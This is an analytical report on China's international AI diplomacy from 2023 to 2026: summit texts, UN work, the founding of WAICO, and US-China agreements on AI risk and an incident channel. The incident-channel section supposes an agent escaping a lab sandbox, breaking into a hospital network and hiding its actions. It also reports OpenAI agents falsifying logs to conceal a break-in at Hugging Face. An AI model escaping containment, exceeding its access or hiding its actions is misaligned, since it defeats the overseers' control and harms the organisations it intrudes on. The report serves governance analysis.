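At meetings on civilian AI, Chinese leaders and diplomats talk less about weapons than about which countries can use AI, who trains their engineers and who writes the rules. They have repeated the same few ideas since October 2023, and in July 2026 they founded the Shanghai-based World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) around them.

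### The summits, from Bletchley to Delhi

Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023 at a Beijing forum on the Belt and Road, China's programme of infrastructure projects abroad. In the Chinese text that China (2025) later filed with a UN commission, the government wrote that AI brings huge opportunities and risks that are hard to foresee, and asked countries to give development and *anquan* equal weight. It also wanted AI to stay under human control, developing countries to have a larger voice, and governments to discuss an international AI body within the UN. Its opposition to exclusive groups and technological monopolies was fairly clearly aimed at the United States, which had tightened its controls on chip exports to China the day before Xi's announcement.

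Two weeks later China joined the United States, 26 other countries and the European Union in signing the Bletchley Declaration at the first AI Safety Summit, in Britain. The signatories agreed that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether or not anyone intended it. The declaration is probably the clearest statement on extreme risk that the Chinese state has signed with other governments. China was not in the smaller group that agreed the next day to work on testing models before release. Britain had chosen who attended that session, so China's absence is poor evidence of what it would have accepted.

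At the Seoul summit in May 2024, China sent a delegation to the ministers' meeting but did not sign the ministers' statement, which described severe risks such as models that evade human oversight or copy themselves. Zhipu AI signed the separate commitments for companies, which do not oblige the Chinese government to check whether Zhipu keeps them.

China signed the statement on inclusive and sustainable AI at the Paris summit in February 2025, while the United States and Britain refused. The text was easy for China to accept because it dealt mostly with access and openness and had little on catastrophic risk. CnAISDA, the network of Chinese institutes, introduced itself to foreigners in Paris, but it cannot sign agreements for the state. At the Delhi summit in February 2026, China and the United States both endorsed a voluntary declaration, which was again mainly about spreading the benefits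 of AI.

| Date and place | Text | Who acted on the Chinese side | What it contains on extreme risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023, Beijing | Global AI Governance Initiative | The state issued it | Human control, in general terms |
| November 2023, Bletchley | Bletchley Declaration | The state signed | Catastrophic harm from the most capable models |
| May 2024, Seoul | Ministers' statement | The state did not sign | Evasion of oversight, self-copying |
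| May 2024, Seoul | Frontier AI Safety Commitments | Zhipu AI signed | Thresholds for intolerable risk |
| July 2024, New York | General Assembly resolution on capacity-building | The state proposed it | Almost nothing |
| February 2025, Paris | Statement on inclusive and sustainable AI | The state signed | Very little |
| July 2025, Shanghai | Global AI Governance Action Plan | The World AI Conference released it | Testing, emergency response |
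| February 2026, Delhi | Summit declaration | The state endorsed it | Very little |
| July 2026, Shanghai | WAICO agreement | The state signed and later ratified it | "Safe" AI among the stated aims |

The Chinese state joined three of the four summit texts but not the Seoul ministerial statement, which had the most detail on loss of control. A single refusal is weak evidence for any explanation of China's motives. The leaders' session held the day before the ministers met had included only the United States, its allies and a few close partners, which probably made the ministers' statement less attractive to Beijing.

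### At the United Nations

On 1 July 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted a Chinese draft resolution on AI capacity-building without a vote. Capacity-building means the training, equipment, data and advice that let a country develop and regulate AI for itself. More than 140 countries co-sponsored the resolution, including the United States. China had co-sponsored a US resolution on safe and trustworthy AI that March. Neither resolution is binding.

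That September, governments agreed to set up an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel's 40 experts serve in a personal capacity and summarise the evidence without telling governments what to do. The dialogue is a meeting for all UN members. General Assembly resolution 79/325 (2025) set the terms for both in August 2025. A draft of those terms, published by the UN (2025), limits the two bodies to "the non-military domain". A Chinese diplomat can therefore praise human control at the dialogue and decline to discuss how it would apply to weapons such as drone swarms.

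According to AI Safety in China, Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu asked the major powers at the Security Council on 24 September 2025 to prevent an arms race in lethal autonomous weapons and to cooperate against terrorists and criminals who misuse AI. At the same meeting, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said the United States would "totally reject" efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI. The next day, Ma supported the UN's new AI panel and dialogue. Neither has that kind of control, so China could support both while giving up almost nothing, and look more cooperative than the United States.

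The dialogue first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, promoted a Global Fund for AI to pay for skills, data and affordable computing power. People and organisations had sent in more than 1,500 submissions beforehand. Graylin and colleagues report that most non-government groups ranked safety first, while governments put capacity-building first. China's emphasis on development is therefore close to what most governments say they want.

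### The 2025 Action Plan, APEC and the World Internet Conference

The most detailed Chinese proposals on AI safety for an international audience are in the Global AI Governance Action Plan, which the World AI Conference (WAIC) in Shanghai released in July 2025. It has 13 proposals on subjects from innovation and infrastructure to sustainability and safety. Concordia AI lists the safety measures, which include:

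- shared platforms for safety tests whose results countries would recognise;
- a global framework for sharing information about threats;
- more research on interpretability and safety;
- safety guidelines for open-source communities.

A shared test could save a good deal of work. A regulator in Malaysia, for instance, could rely on a cybersecurity evaluation done in Shanghai or London instead of repeating it. But regulators would first have to agree on what to test, and China's own chatbot test includes political criteria that few other countries would adopt. The plan also has less official backing than its title suggests, since it was issued in the conference's name, not the central government's, and Concordia AI could find no government body in charge of carrying it out.

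Premier Li Qiang told the same conference that humanity should always control AI, much as he had the year before, and proposed a global AI cooperation organisation. Officials from more than 30 countries and international organisations then met in Shanghai, where Ma invited governments to help design the proposed body. The official account of that meeting covered risk but emphasised the gap between rich and poor countries.

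Xi repeated the proposal in November 2025 at the leaders' meeting of APEC, the forum of Pacific economies, in South Korea. He said the new organisation would promote cooperation on development strategies, governance rules and technical standards. The leaders also adopted an APEC AI Initiative for 2026 to 2030, which mainly concerns development, though it mentions security and reliability. Xi put AI on the agenda for the 2026 meeting in Shenzhen. APEC suits China's approach because it deals with economic cooperation and its members include the United States, which has rejected most other routes to global AI governance.

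That same month, a group of experts went much further than any of these officials in a report published by the AI safety programme of the World Internet Conference, which the CAC organises. Zeng Yi and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University led the report, which had about 40 contributors. The group warned that advanced AI could endanger "even human survival". They wanted governments to restrict the use of AI in chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and missile-related work, and to agree on emergency procedures through the UN. These procedures could include suspending experiments and taking models out of use if an early-warning system found a catastrophic danger.

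This comes close to describing an international stop button. CAC officials very likely know about it, since their agency runs the conference, but hosting a report does not mean adopting it. *AI Safety in China #24* notes that the official accounts of the conference's opening and plenary sessions barely mentioned AI and did not mention AI safety.

### Five themes and the interests behind them

China has called for the UN to play a central role in AI governance. Every member has a vote in the General Assembly, and developing countries form the majority, so China has better prospects there than at a summit whose host chooses the guests and writes the first draft. Governments also have more influence in the UN than companies or campaign groups do, which suits China because it is wary of both.

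China presents equal access to AI for developing countries as an aim of its policy. Many of these countries have few AI engineers and little computing power, and China can offer them training and cheap models. In return, it gains customers and diplomatic support. However, the commerce ministry's draft export controls could work against equal access, and China has long criticised the United States for restricting technology in this way.

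Sovereignty, meaning each state's right to choose its own path in AI, protects small countries from pressure to buy from one side and also shields Chinese censorship and surveillance from foreign criticism.

China's opposition to technology blocs is mostly a complaint about American export controls and the alliances that enforce them. Yin Hejun, the science minister, told the 2025 meeting in Shanghai that technological monopolies were one of the main challenges in AI. Chinese companies would benefit directly if other governments stopped restricting chip exports.

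Human control of AI is the easiest principle for China to endorse, because no government opposes it. Endorsing it also reassures people at home and abroad that China takes the danger seriously.

Small countries have reason to want a vote on rules that will affect them, even if China serves its own interests by saying so.

### WAICO

At a June 2026 press conference on a government white paper about global governance, officials said that China was speeding up preparations for the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, or WAICO (Fudan University's *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026)). They presented the organization as a response to the Global South's call to close the digital divide, according to CGTN (2026). No country had yet formally announced that it would join, according to Stan's *World AI Cooperation Organization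 founded in Shanghai* (2026). On 16 July, 29 countries, including China, signed the founding agreement.

360.ru (2026), a Russian news site, lists the original members. Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) lists eight more that signed two weeks later.

| Region | Signed on 16 July 2026 | Signed on 30 or 31 July |
|---|---|---|
| Africa | Algeria, Cameroon, Congo, Ethiopia, Kenya, Lesotho, Mozambique, Senegal, South Africa, Zambia | Sudan, Tanzania, Togo |
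| Asia | Cambodia, China, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar, Oman, Pakistan, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan | Brunei, Iran, Vietnam |
| Europe and the Caucasus | Belarus, Russia, Serbia | Georgia |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | Brazil, Cuba, Nicaragua, Venezuela | Dominica |

By 9 November the foreign ministry counted 38 founding members. No major Western democracy had signed in July, and none of the 37 countries in the table belongs to the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies. India is not in the table either. It belongs to the Shanghai Cooperation Organization, a Eurasian political and security group, but is absent from the list of leaders in that group's AI declaration (Geopolitechs' *AI in Council of Heads of State of the Shanghai Cooperation Organization*). All nine countries whose leaders made the declaration have joined WAICO. WAICO therefore draws partly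 on China's existing partnerships, but Brazil, Indonesia, Kenya and South Africa also have close ties with the West and are hard to dismiss as Chinese clients.

The agreement makes WAICO an independent intergovernmental organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter, according to *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment* (2026) from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. WAICO is meant to promote cooperation and global governance, and to steer AI in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction". *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from the RCC, a group of mostly post-Soviet communications authorities, also lists increasing access to AI technology and services as an aim. According to the Russian site Klerk.ru (2026), WAICO will help members share experience and technology, align their national strategies, run joint research and teaching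 projects, and bring AI into industry and medicine.

These official and press accounts give the organisation's aims and seat, but no voting rule, budget or list of governing bodies. They also do not mention any power to inspect a laboratory, investigate an accident or give orders to a member. As described, WAICO would work more like a development agency than a regulator, though how it operates will depend heavily on the missing details. If China pays most of the budget and appoints the head, the other members will have less say than a one-country, one-vote rule would suggest.

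WAICO is also still being set up. China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November (Beijing Daily, 2026). Three days later, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said China was the first country to ratify and would now get the organisation running, with a focus on practical cooperation and training for the Global South (Yicai, 2026). The Russian government then accepted the agreement and told its foreign ministry to notify Beijing (Tatar-inform, 2026). Klerk.ru reports that both the agreement and the Russian decree took effect on 26 November, though that date may apply only to the decree. The other signatories have shown that they intend to join, but most treaties bind a country only after it ratifies or accepts them.

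### Xi's speech in July 2026

Xi opened the World AI Conference on 17 July, the day after the signing ceremony. He called WAICO "an important milestone in the history of AI development" (Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026)).

China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) reports that he promised developing countries 5,000 training places over five years. In the same period, China will bring Mazu, its AI system for early warning of dangerous weather, to 30 countries. It will also set up AI application centres with six groups of countries, including ASEAN (the South-East Asian bloc), the African Union, the League of Arab States and BRICS.

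The training programme offers 5,000 places over five years, or 1,000 a year. Split evenly among the 134 members of the Group of 77, the main UN coalition of developing countries, that is only about seven or eight places per country each year. This could make a real difference to a small regulator in Lesotho, but very little to Indonesia, which has more than 280 million people. The weather system may well help more people than the training, since flood warnings are useful even to people who never use a computer.

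Xi was less specific about risk. He said China would improve its laws, policies, technical standards and ethical guidelines to keep AI "safe, reliable and controllable". He also called for measures to prevent loss of control, which was new for him. An AI safety researcher at the conference joked to Paul Triolo, one of Graylin's co-authors, that Xi's remarks on safety "could have been written by me". The speech gave numbers and partners for the training, the centres and the weather warnings, but reports of it include no similar details on loss of control. Xi could, for example, have offered to let foreign scientists test Chinese models, or promised to tell other governments when a model escapes from a sandbox.

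### Answering a demand or building a market?

Chinese officials describe WAICO as a response to other forums leaving countries out. In 2024 the UN's advisory body on AI found that 118 countries, mostly in the Global South, belonged to none of the seven non-UN international AI governance initiatives it examined. More than 140 governments co-sponsored the capacity-building resolution, and governments put the same subject first in Geneva. Guterres attended the WAICO signing ceremony and called the organisation a "natural development" of Xi's 2023 initiative. "Every nation needs a seat at the table," he said. Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, Kazakhstan's president, thought WAICO could become a leading institution in global AI.

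The way China set up WAICO is stronger evidence for the sceptical reading than guests' praise at the opening ceremony is against it. China proposed the organisation, hosts it and acts as depositary, the government that keeps the treaty and records who has joined. China Economic Review, summarising a report by the Chinese outlet Caixin, described the launch as a push to shape global technology governance "outside the United Nations system", which is in tension with years of Chinese speeches about the UN's central role. Wang Yi, the foreign minister, told his Pakistani counterpart that China had worked with "like-minded countries" (志同道合国家) to create WAICO, as 吳 reports in *中國成立世界人工智能合作組織29國參與 促進AI國際合作全球治理*. China objects when Western governments choose their partners that way, although it says WAICO is open to any country that wants to join.

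Chinese diplomats say WAICO is compatible with the UN's work on AI. Ma said in 2025 that it could complement the UN's panel and dialogue, and Klerk.ru's summary describes WAICO as using the UN as its central platform. The UN bodies can't train many engineers without funding, so a second source of training would be useful even if it served China's interests.

An example shows how the two motives combine. Suppose Kenya's health ministry sends 20 engineers to Shanghai, where they learn to adapt one of Alibaba's open-weight Qwen models and run it on Huawei chips. They return home and build a system for reading X-rays, which the ministry badly wanted and no Western summit had offered. The ministry will probably also buy more Huawei chips, because its engineers know how to use them. Kenya would still be freer than if it subscribed to a Chinese online service, since nobody can take back the model's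 weights and the engineers could move them to other hardware. If China also trained officials to write the rules for medical AI, those rules might favour products tested to Chinese standards.

Graylin concludes that the competitive reading is right about China's intent and the complementary reading is right about the substance of WAICO's work, which closely matches the proposed UN fund. That seems right, and American and European aid has often had the same mix of motives. The test is how much choice members keep. If they could spend WAICO's money on American chips or a French model, the case for the competitive reading would be much weaker. Graylin recommends that Western governments ask for observer status and take part in the work on evaluation standards, because staying away would leave the whole subject of training to China.

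### How much of this is about extreme risk?

China's civilian AI policy at international summits and the UN has mostly concerned development. The capacity-building resolution, the APEC initiative and the published aims of WAICO contain almost nothing about catastrophic risk. The Action Plan includes useful safety measures, but they appear among proposals on infrastructure and innovation. The experts at the World Internet Conference wrote the most about human survival but had the least power to act on it. Apart from the Bletchley Declaration, the texts that discuss extreme risk in the most detail generally commit the state to the least.

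The audience is part of the explanation. Diplomats who want signatures from developing countries such as Ethiopia will talk about what those countries have asked for, and none of them is close to building a superintelligence. Domestic priorities probably matter too. Graylin expects Chinese regulators, who are mainly concerned with controlling information, to give little support to proposals about loss of control, but thinks joint work against people who would use AI for cyber, biological or chemical attacks has better prospects.

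He also found more interest in one form of extreme-risk governance than the official texts suggest. Several people at the 2026 conference raised, without prompting, the idea of an international standard for safety evaluations, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and possibly linked to the UN. They were speaking privately, however, and a model's tendency to deceive is far harder to measure than the uranium that IAEA inspectors check. WAICO could still start with something simpler, such as a common form for reporting AI accidents. Its first work programme will show whether members want any of this, or whether the founding agreement includes the word "safe" mainly because no government would leave it out.

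## What have China and the United States agreed about AI risk?

The United States has not joined WAICO, so Chinese and American officials discuss AI risk mostly in talks between their two governments. Since 2024 they have agreed that humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons. They have also agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI and to set up a channel for AI incidents. An American official also reports an agreement on military decisions, but the Chinese account of the same meeting does not mention it.

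### Geneva and Lima, 2024

Chinese and American officials held their first government dialogue on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. A foreign ministry official responsible for North America led the Chinese side, and officials from the White House and the State Department led the American one. They issued no joint statement. The Americans said they had raised the misuse of AI, including by China, and the Chinese complained about American restrictions on their AI industry. The two governments did not hold a second round before President Joe Biden left office.

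Biden and Xi reached one agreement when they met in Lima on 16 November 2024, affirming that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their published accounts of the meeting. The United States, Britain and France had already taken this position in 2022, so the main change was that China now took it too.

The commitment is narrow. A president could order a nuclear strike because an AI system misread satellite data and reported incoming missiles, and the commitment would still be met, since a human made the decision. The statement also includes no means of verification, and neither government gave up anything it is known to have wanted. But its wording is clear and both sides published it, unlike the military agreement reported two years later.

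### Beijing, May 2026

Donald Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) opened with an agreement to build "a constructive relationship of strategic stability" and presented the results as deals for American workers, farmers and industry. The Chinese account, in Geopolitechs' *Trump-Xi Summit Day One*, also recorded discussions of the Middle East, Ukraine and the Korean Peninsula.

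AI was mostly in the background at the Trump–Xi meeting in Beijing. A contributor to DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* found only a few trade deals even remotely relevant to science and technology, but thought the start of new institutions to deal with the two countries' mutual vulnerabilities was a profound achievement. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) argued that the meeting had made the handling of AI more pragmatic.

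Sometime before September, the two sides also discussed how to notify each other of AI incidents serious enough to affect national security, according to Infostart's *Az Egyesült Államok és Kína közvetlen kommunikációs csatornát hoz létre MI-incidensekre* (2026). Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said at the time that the two leading AI powers needed to be more transparent with each other.

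### Washington, September 2026

After Xi's state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September, the White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange "by November 2026", and a communication channel for "SI incidents". The Chinese government's English text is almost identical, but it refers to a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" and "AI incidents", and schedules the next exchange "in November". ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both texts. The Chinese-language version, Xinhua's *中美达成八点成果共识* (2026), lists the dialogue and the channel seventh among eight outcomes.

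The two militaries also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention as soon as possible. The memorandum is separate from the AI channel, but officers might use it if, for example, an autonomous drone crossed a border by mistake.

In a speech at the UN on 22 September, Trump asked all countries to adopt the name "super intelligence" and repeated his opposition to regulating AI. He later met Xi and wrote that Xi "seemed to like" the new name, Mint reported. The White House went further and announced that the two leaders had agreed on the term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

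The Chinese foreign ministry neither confirmed nor denied this. In Xinhua's *外交部发言人就人工智能问题答记者问* (2026), a spokesperson said that China "attaches importance to" (重视) the American position and "respects" (尊重) the American wording. The spokesperson continued to use *rengong zhineng* (人工智能), the ordinary Chinese term for AI. The ministry's answer does not support the White House's claim, because respecting another government's wording is different from adopting it.

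The difference in wording could cause misunderstandings, since prominent Chinese scientists have signed warnings about superintelligence in its stricter sense. If an American official called to report a chatbot's data leak as an "SI incident", a Chinese official who took the term literally might think something far worse had happened.

Xi said more about AI at the White House than appears in the list of outcomes. According to Xinhua's *习近平同美国总统特朗普会谈* (2026), he said the two countries should each use their strengths and "not guard against each other" (而不是相互设防), keep talking about risks and benefits, jointly prevent people from misusing AI, and keep the technology under human control. The remark about guarding against each other is most likely a complaint about American chip controls. Xinhua reported that Trump said AI concerns the future of humanity and that the two countries should continue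 their dialogue.

Trade officials run the new dialogue. According to the commerce ministry's account in Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*, the trade teams met in New York and Washington from 20 to 23 September and agreed that Vice Premier He Lifeng and Bessent would set up the dialogue under the existing trade mechanism. The teams held the first session during that round, so both governments called the November session the "next" one.

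Bessent and He already prepare the summits, so the dialogue has better access to the two leaders than the Geneva talks had. Their role also exposes AI safety to trade disputes. An official could withhold cooperation on incidents to get better access to chips, and the dialogue might collapse if the trade talks did. The CAC, which knows most about regulating Chinese AI, has no publicly stated role in leading the dialogue.

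### Shenzhen, November 2026

In a speech before the next summit, Bessent said he expected the two sides to use the dialogue to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release and on "keeping human judgment firmly in command", according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a Russian state report. The channel would also let either side promptly warn the other of serious incidents. Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* reports that he also said Americans should have no illusions about their differences with China on AI.

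Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the APEC leaders' meeting and in the same week as the CCW's review conference on autonomous weapons. The next day Bessent told the broadcaster CNBC that the two leaders had agreed on human involvement in military decisions made with AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes three versions of the agreement, which differ in how much they would require:

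- humans should always take part in "any military decisions that SI makes";
- SI should not be "autonomous for major military actions";
- "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

Under the first version, a person would have to take part each time a drone chose a target. Under the third, a general could order an attack on an island and let a thousand drones choose their own targets. The PLA could accept the third version without changing much, because most of its writers already favour human command of whole campaigns. The first version would restrict both armed forces far more than China's proposed ban on autonomous weapons would, and neither government has said it would accept such a limit.

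In the full Chinese text, Xinhua's *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (2026), Xi has one sentence on AI, after passages on Taiwan, trade, drugs, migration and telephone fraud. He said the two countries should communicate and coordinate more, guard against AI's *anquan* risks, and "ensure that AI always remains under human control" (确保人工智能始终处于人类控制之下). The text does not mention military decisions, the dialogue or the incident channel, but it reports that both sides agreed to draw up an action plan for the relationship as a whole.

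When Xinhua paraphrased Trump in September, it used 人工智能 ("artificial intelligence"). In November it used *chaoji zhineng* (超级智能), or "super intelligence", for Trump but kept the ordinary term for Xi. This matched the foreign ministry's promise to respect the American term without adopting it. The November text makes super intelligence sound more like an export than a danger, because it has Trump listing it with farm products and energy as a field for more cooperation.

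Trump gave the American broadcaster NBC a different impression, saying that he and Xi had agreed it was good to have some limits, at least minimal ones. When the interviewer asked what "minimal" meant, he replied that they had not discussed definitions (張, in *APEC｜特朗普：有與習主席討論AI*).

VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement after the talks included the military agreement. Bessent could still be right, because summaries of such meetings are selective, and Meng Xiangqing had told the Singapore defence conference in May that humans must keep the final decision over weapons. But Beijing published the nuclear commitment in 2024, so it can confirm such an agreement when it wants to. Until Chinese officials confirm this one, it is best treated as an American account of what was said.

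### How an incident channel would work

A channel for AI incidents works only if someone notices the incident, tells the government, decides that it is serious enough to report abroad, and reaches a person on the other side who can act on it. The two governments have agreed on the channel, but most of the details in the table are suggestions that American analysts made to VOA after the September summit.

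| Question | What the governments have announced | What analysts suggest |
|---|---|---|
| What is the channel for? | "AI incidents" or "SI incidents"; Bessent adds prompt warnings of serious ones | Accidents during research as well as deliberate attacks (Melanie Sisson, Brookings Institution) |
| Who must report an incident at home? | No rule | Major AI companies, under a legal duty in each country (Paul Triolo, DGA-Albright Stonebridge) |
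| What triggers a call? | No threshold | An agent gaining unauthorised access in either country (Triolo), or serious physical or economic harm (Kyle Chan, Brookings) |
| Who answers? | No named office | Dedicated technical staff at safety institutes or new regulators (Triolo) |
| When do the leaders get involved? | No rule | Quickly, if nuclear command systems or similarly critical infrastructure are affected (Sisson) |

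For example, an agent under test in a Chinese laboratory might escape from its sandbox and break into an American hospital's network. The hospital would probably notice first, but would see only an intruder, perhaps using a server in a third country. The laboratory might not know where its agent had gone, or even that it had escaped, since agents can try to hide what they do. OpenAI's agents, for instance, falsified logs to try to hide their break-in at Hugging Face. The channel therefore has to carry questions ("Is this yours?") as well as warnings.

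The laboratory would then have to tell the Chinese government, but China's 2025 guide to AI emergencies is only advice, and the generative AI rules do not cover unreleased models. A laboratory that feared punishment might spend a few days trying to fix the problem quietly. The government cannot warn another country about an accident it has not heard of, so Triolo's domestic reporting duty is the most important missing step.

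In this case, under Triolo's proposed threshold, Chinese officials would call as soon as they knew that the agent had entered the hospital's network. Under Chan's, they might wait until computers failed and doctors had to turn patients away. Triolo's threshold leaves time to contain the agent, but it could lead to calls about minor break-ins every week, and officials who get too many calls stop taking them seriously. Chan's would reserve the channel for emergencies, but some calls would come too late.

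American officials would have to decide whether to believe the call, because a government that had attacked the hospital on purpose could also blame a rogue agent. The Chinese caller could make the claim more credible by sharing the agent's identifiers and logs and by shutting it down while American engineers watched the traffic stop. Both sides would need technical staff who could exchange such data within hours. But a useful log might also show how the agent got in, and its owner may regard that method as a secret. Triolo thinks the channel could stay useful when relations are tense, but expects its survival to depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information.

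China has no obvious office to take calls on the channel. CnAISDA began without visible staff of its own. CNCERT, which already issues warnings about AI agents, seems better suited. On 19 November the details of the channel were still to be settled "in the coming days", according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA*. It is unclear whether the dialogue's November session took place.

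### Liu Chong's alternative to a single red line

The Chinese expert Liu Chong has proposed that the two countries agree on shared terms for AI risks and on graded responses, rather than on one fixed red line. Shared terms would address a real problem, because *anquan* and *shikong* (loss of control) are as ambiguous as "super intelligence". If Chinese officials reported a *shikong* incident, the Americans would need to know whether a program had merely malfunctioned or whether nobody could shut it down.

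Graded responses would also help with the dispute over thresholds, because neither government would have to choose between reporting everything and reporting only disasters. In the hospital example, the two technical offices might exchange a short notice when the agent first got in, hold an urgent call when it began to spread, and bring in senior officials if it threatened patients. The governments could start with the lowest grade, which requires little trust, and add the others later.

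There is also a good argument for a fixed line, such as "no AI may copy itself without permission". Everyone can see when a government has ignored it, whereas graded responses let officials argue that an incident belongs in a lower grade. A graded scale may also never require a developer to stop. But a fixed line needs an enforcer, and the red lines that scientists drew up in Beijing in 2024 never had one. Liu's graded approach looks more workable for accidents that people can contain and repair. For an irreversible loss of control, the highest grade would have to include an order to stop, which would make that grade a red line.

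Some American analysts also favour starting small. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University told VOA that the most realistic goal is for the two countries to discuss how each sees the risks and what it can do at home to reduce them. In China, Wu Xinbo of Fudan University said after the Shenzhen meeting that working teams should now communicate more to put the leaders' understandings into practice (Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026)).

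### What stands in the way

Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened limits on advanced chips, including those that Chinese organisations rent in data centres abroad. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected. Bessent said that Nvidia's H200 was still the most advanced chip Chinese buyers could get with a licence, and that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. Chinese officials see the controls as an attempt to hold China back, so they are likely to suspect that American safety proposals have the same purpose.

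Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former White House official, thinks the limited results of September may be close to the most that China and the United States can agree on. The United States is ahead in AI, he said, but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. Both governments therefore have a reason to refuse limits, which might erase the American lead or prevent China from ever closing the gap. McGuire still thinks dialogue can help both governments understand the risks and build some confidence.

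Verifying an agreement is harder than holding talks. Neither government has announced any right to inspect the other's laboratories, and each would worry that inspectors were collecting secrets. The military agreement that Bessent described has the same problem, because an army would be very reluctant to let a rival examine the software that would show whether a person approved each target.

Chinese demands for American companies to disclose more add to the dispute. The demands have some basis, because many of the best-known escapes of 2026 involved American models, including the OpenAI agents that entered Hugging Face and an Australian government health data portal. But Chinese companies are hardly more open, and CAICT anonymises most of its test results. Requiring companies in both countries to publish the same kind of incident report would be fairer than demanding disclosure from only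 one side.

The two governments also disagree about where their talks should lead. Foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun called the dialogue an "important pathway" towards AI that benefits everyone, and wanted the UN to play the central role in governing it, according to Yeni Şafak's *China hails US AI dialogue as pathway for global governance*. Trump told the APEC meeting that the United States opposed and would not allow "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence, though he accepted that the technology had "some bad elements" that people must manage carefully. His position leaves room for agreements between the two governments, but very little for the UN rules that Guo wants.

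Bessent has named several subjects on which those narrower agreements might be possible, including AI agents that nobody can control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to terrorists or criminals. Unlike an agreement on military AI, these would not require either government to limit its own armed forces.

Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. If they put Bessent's claim about military decisions in writing there, in both English and Chinese, they would have to choose between the wordings "any military decisions" and "major military operations".
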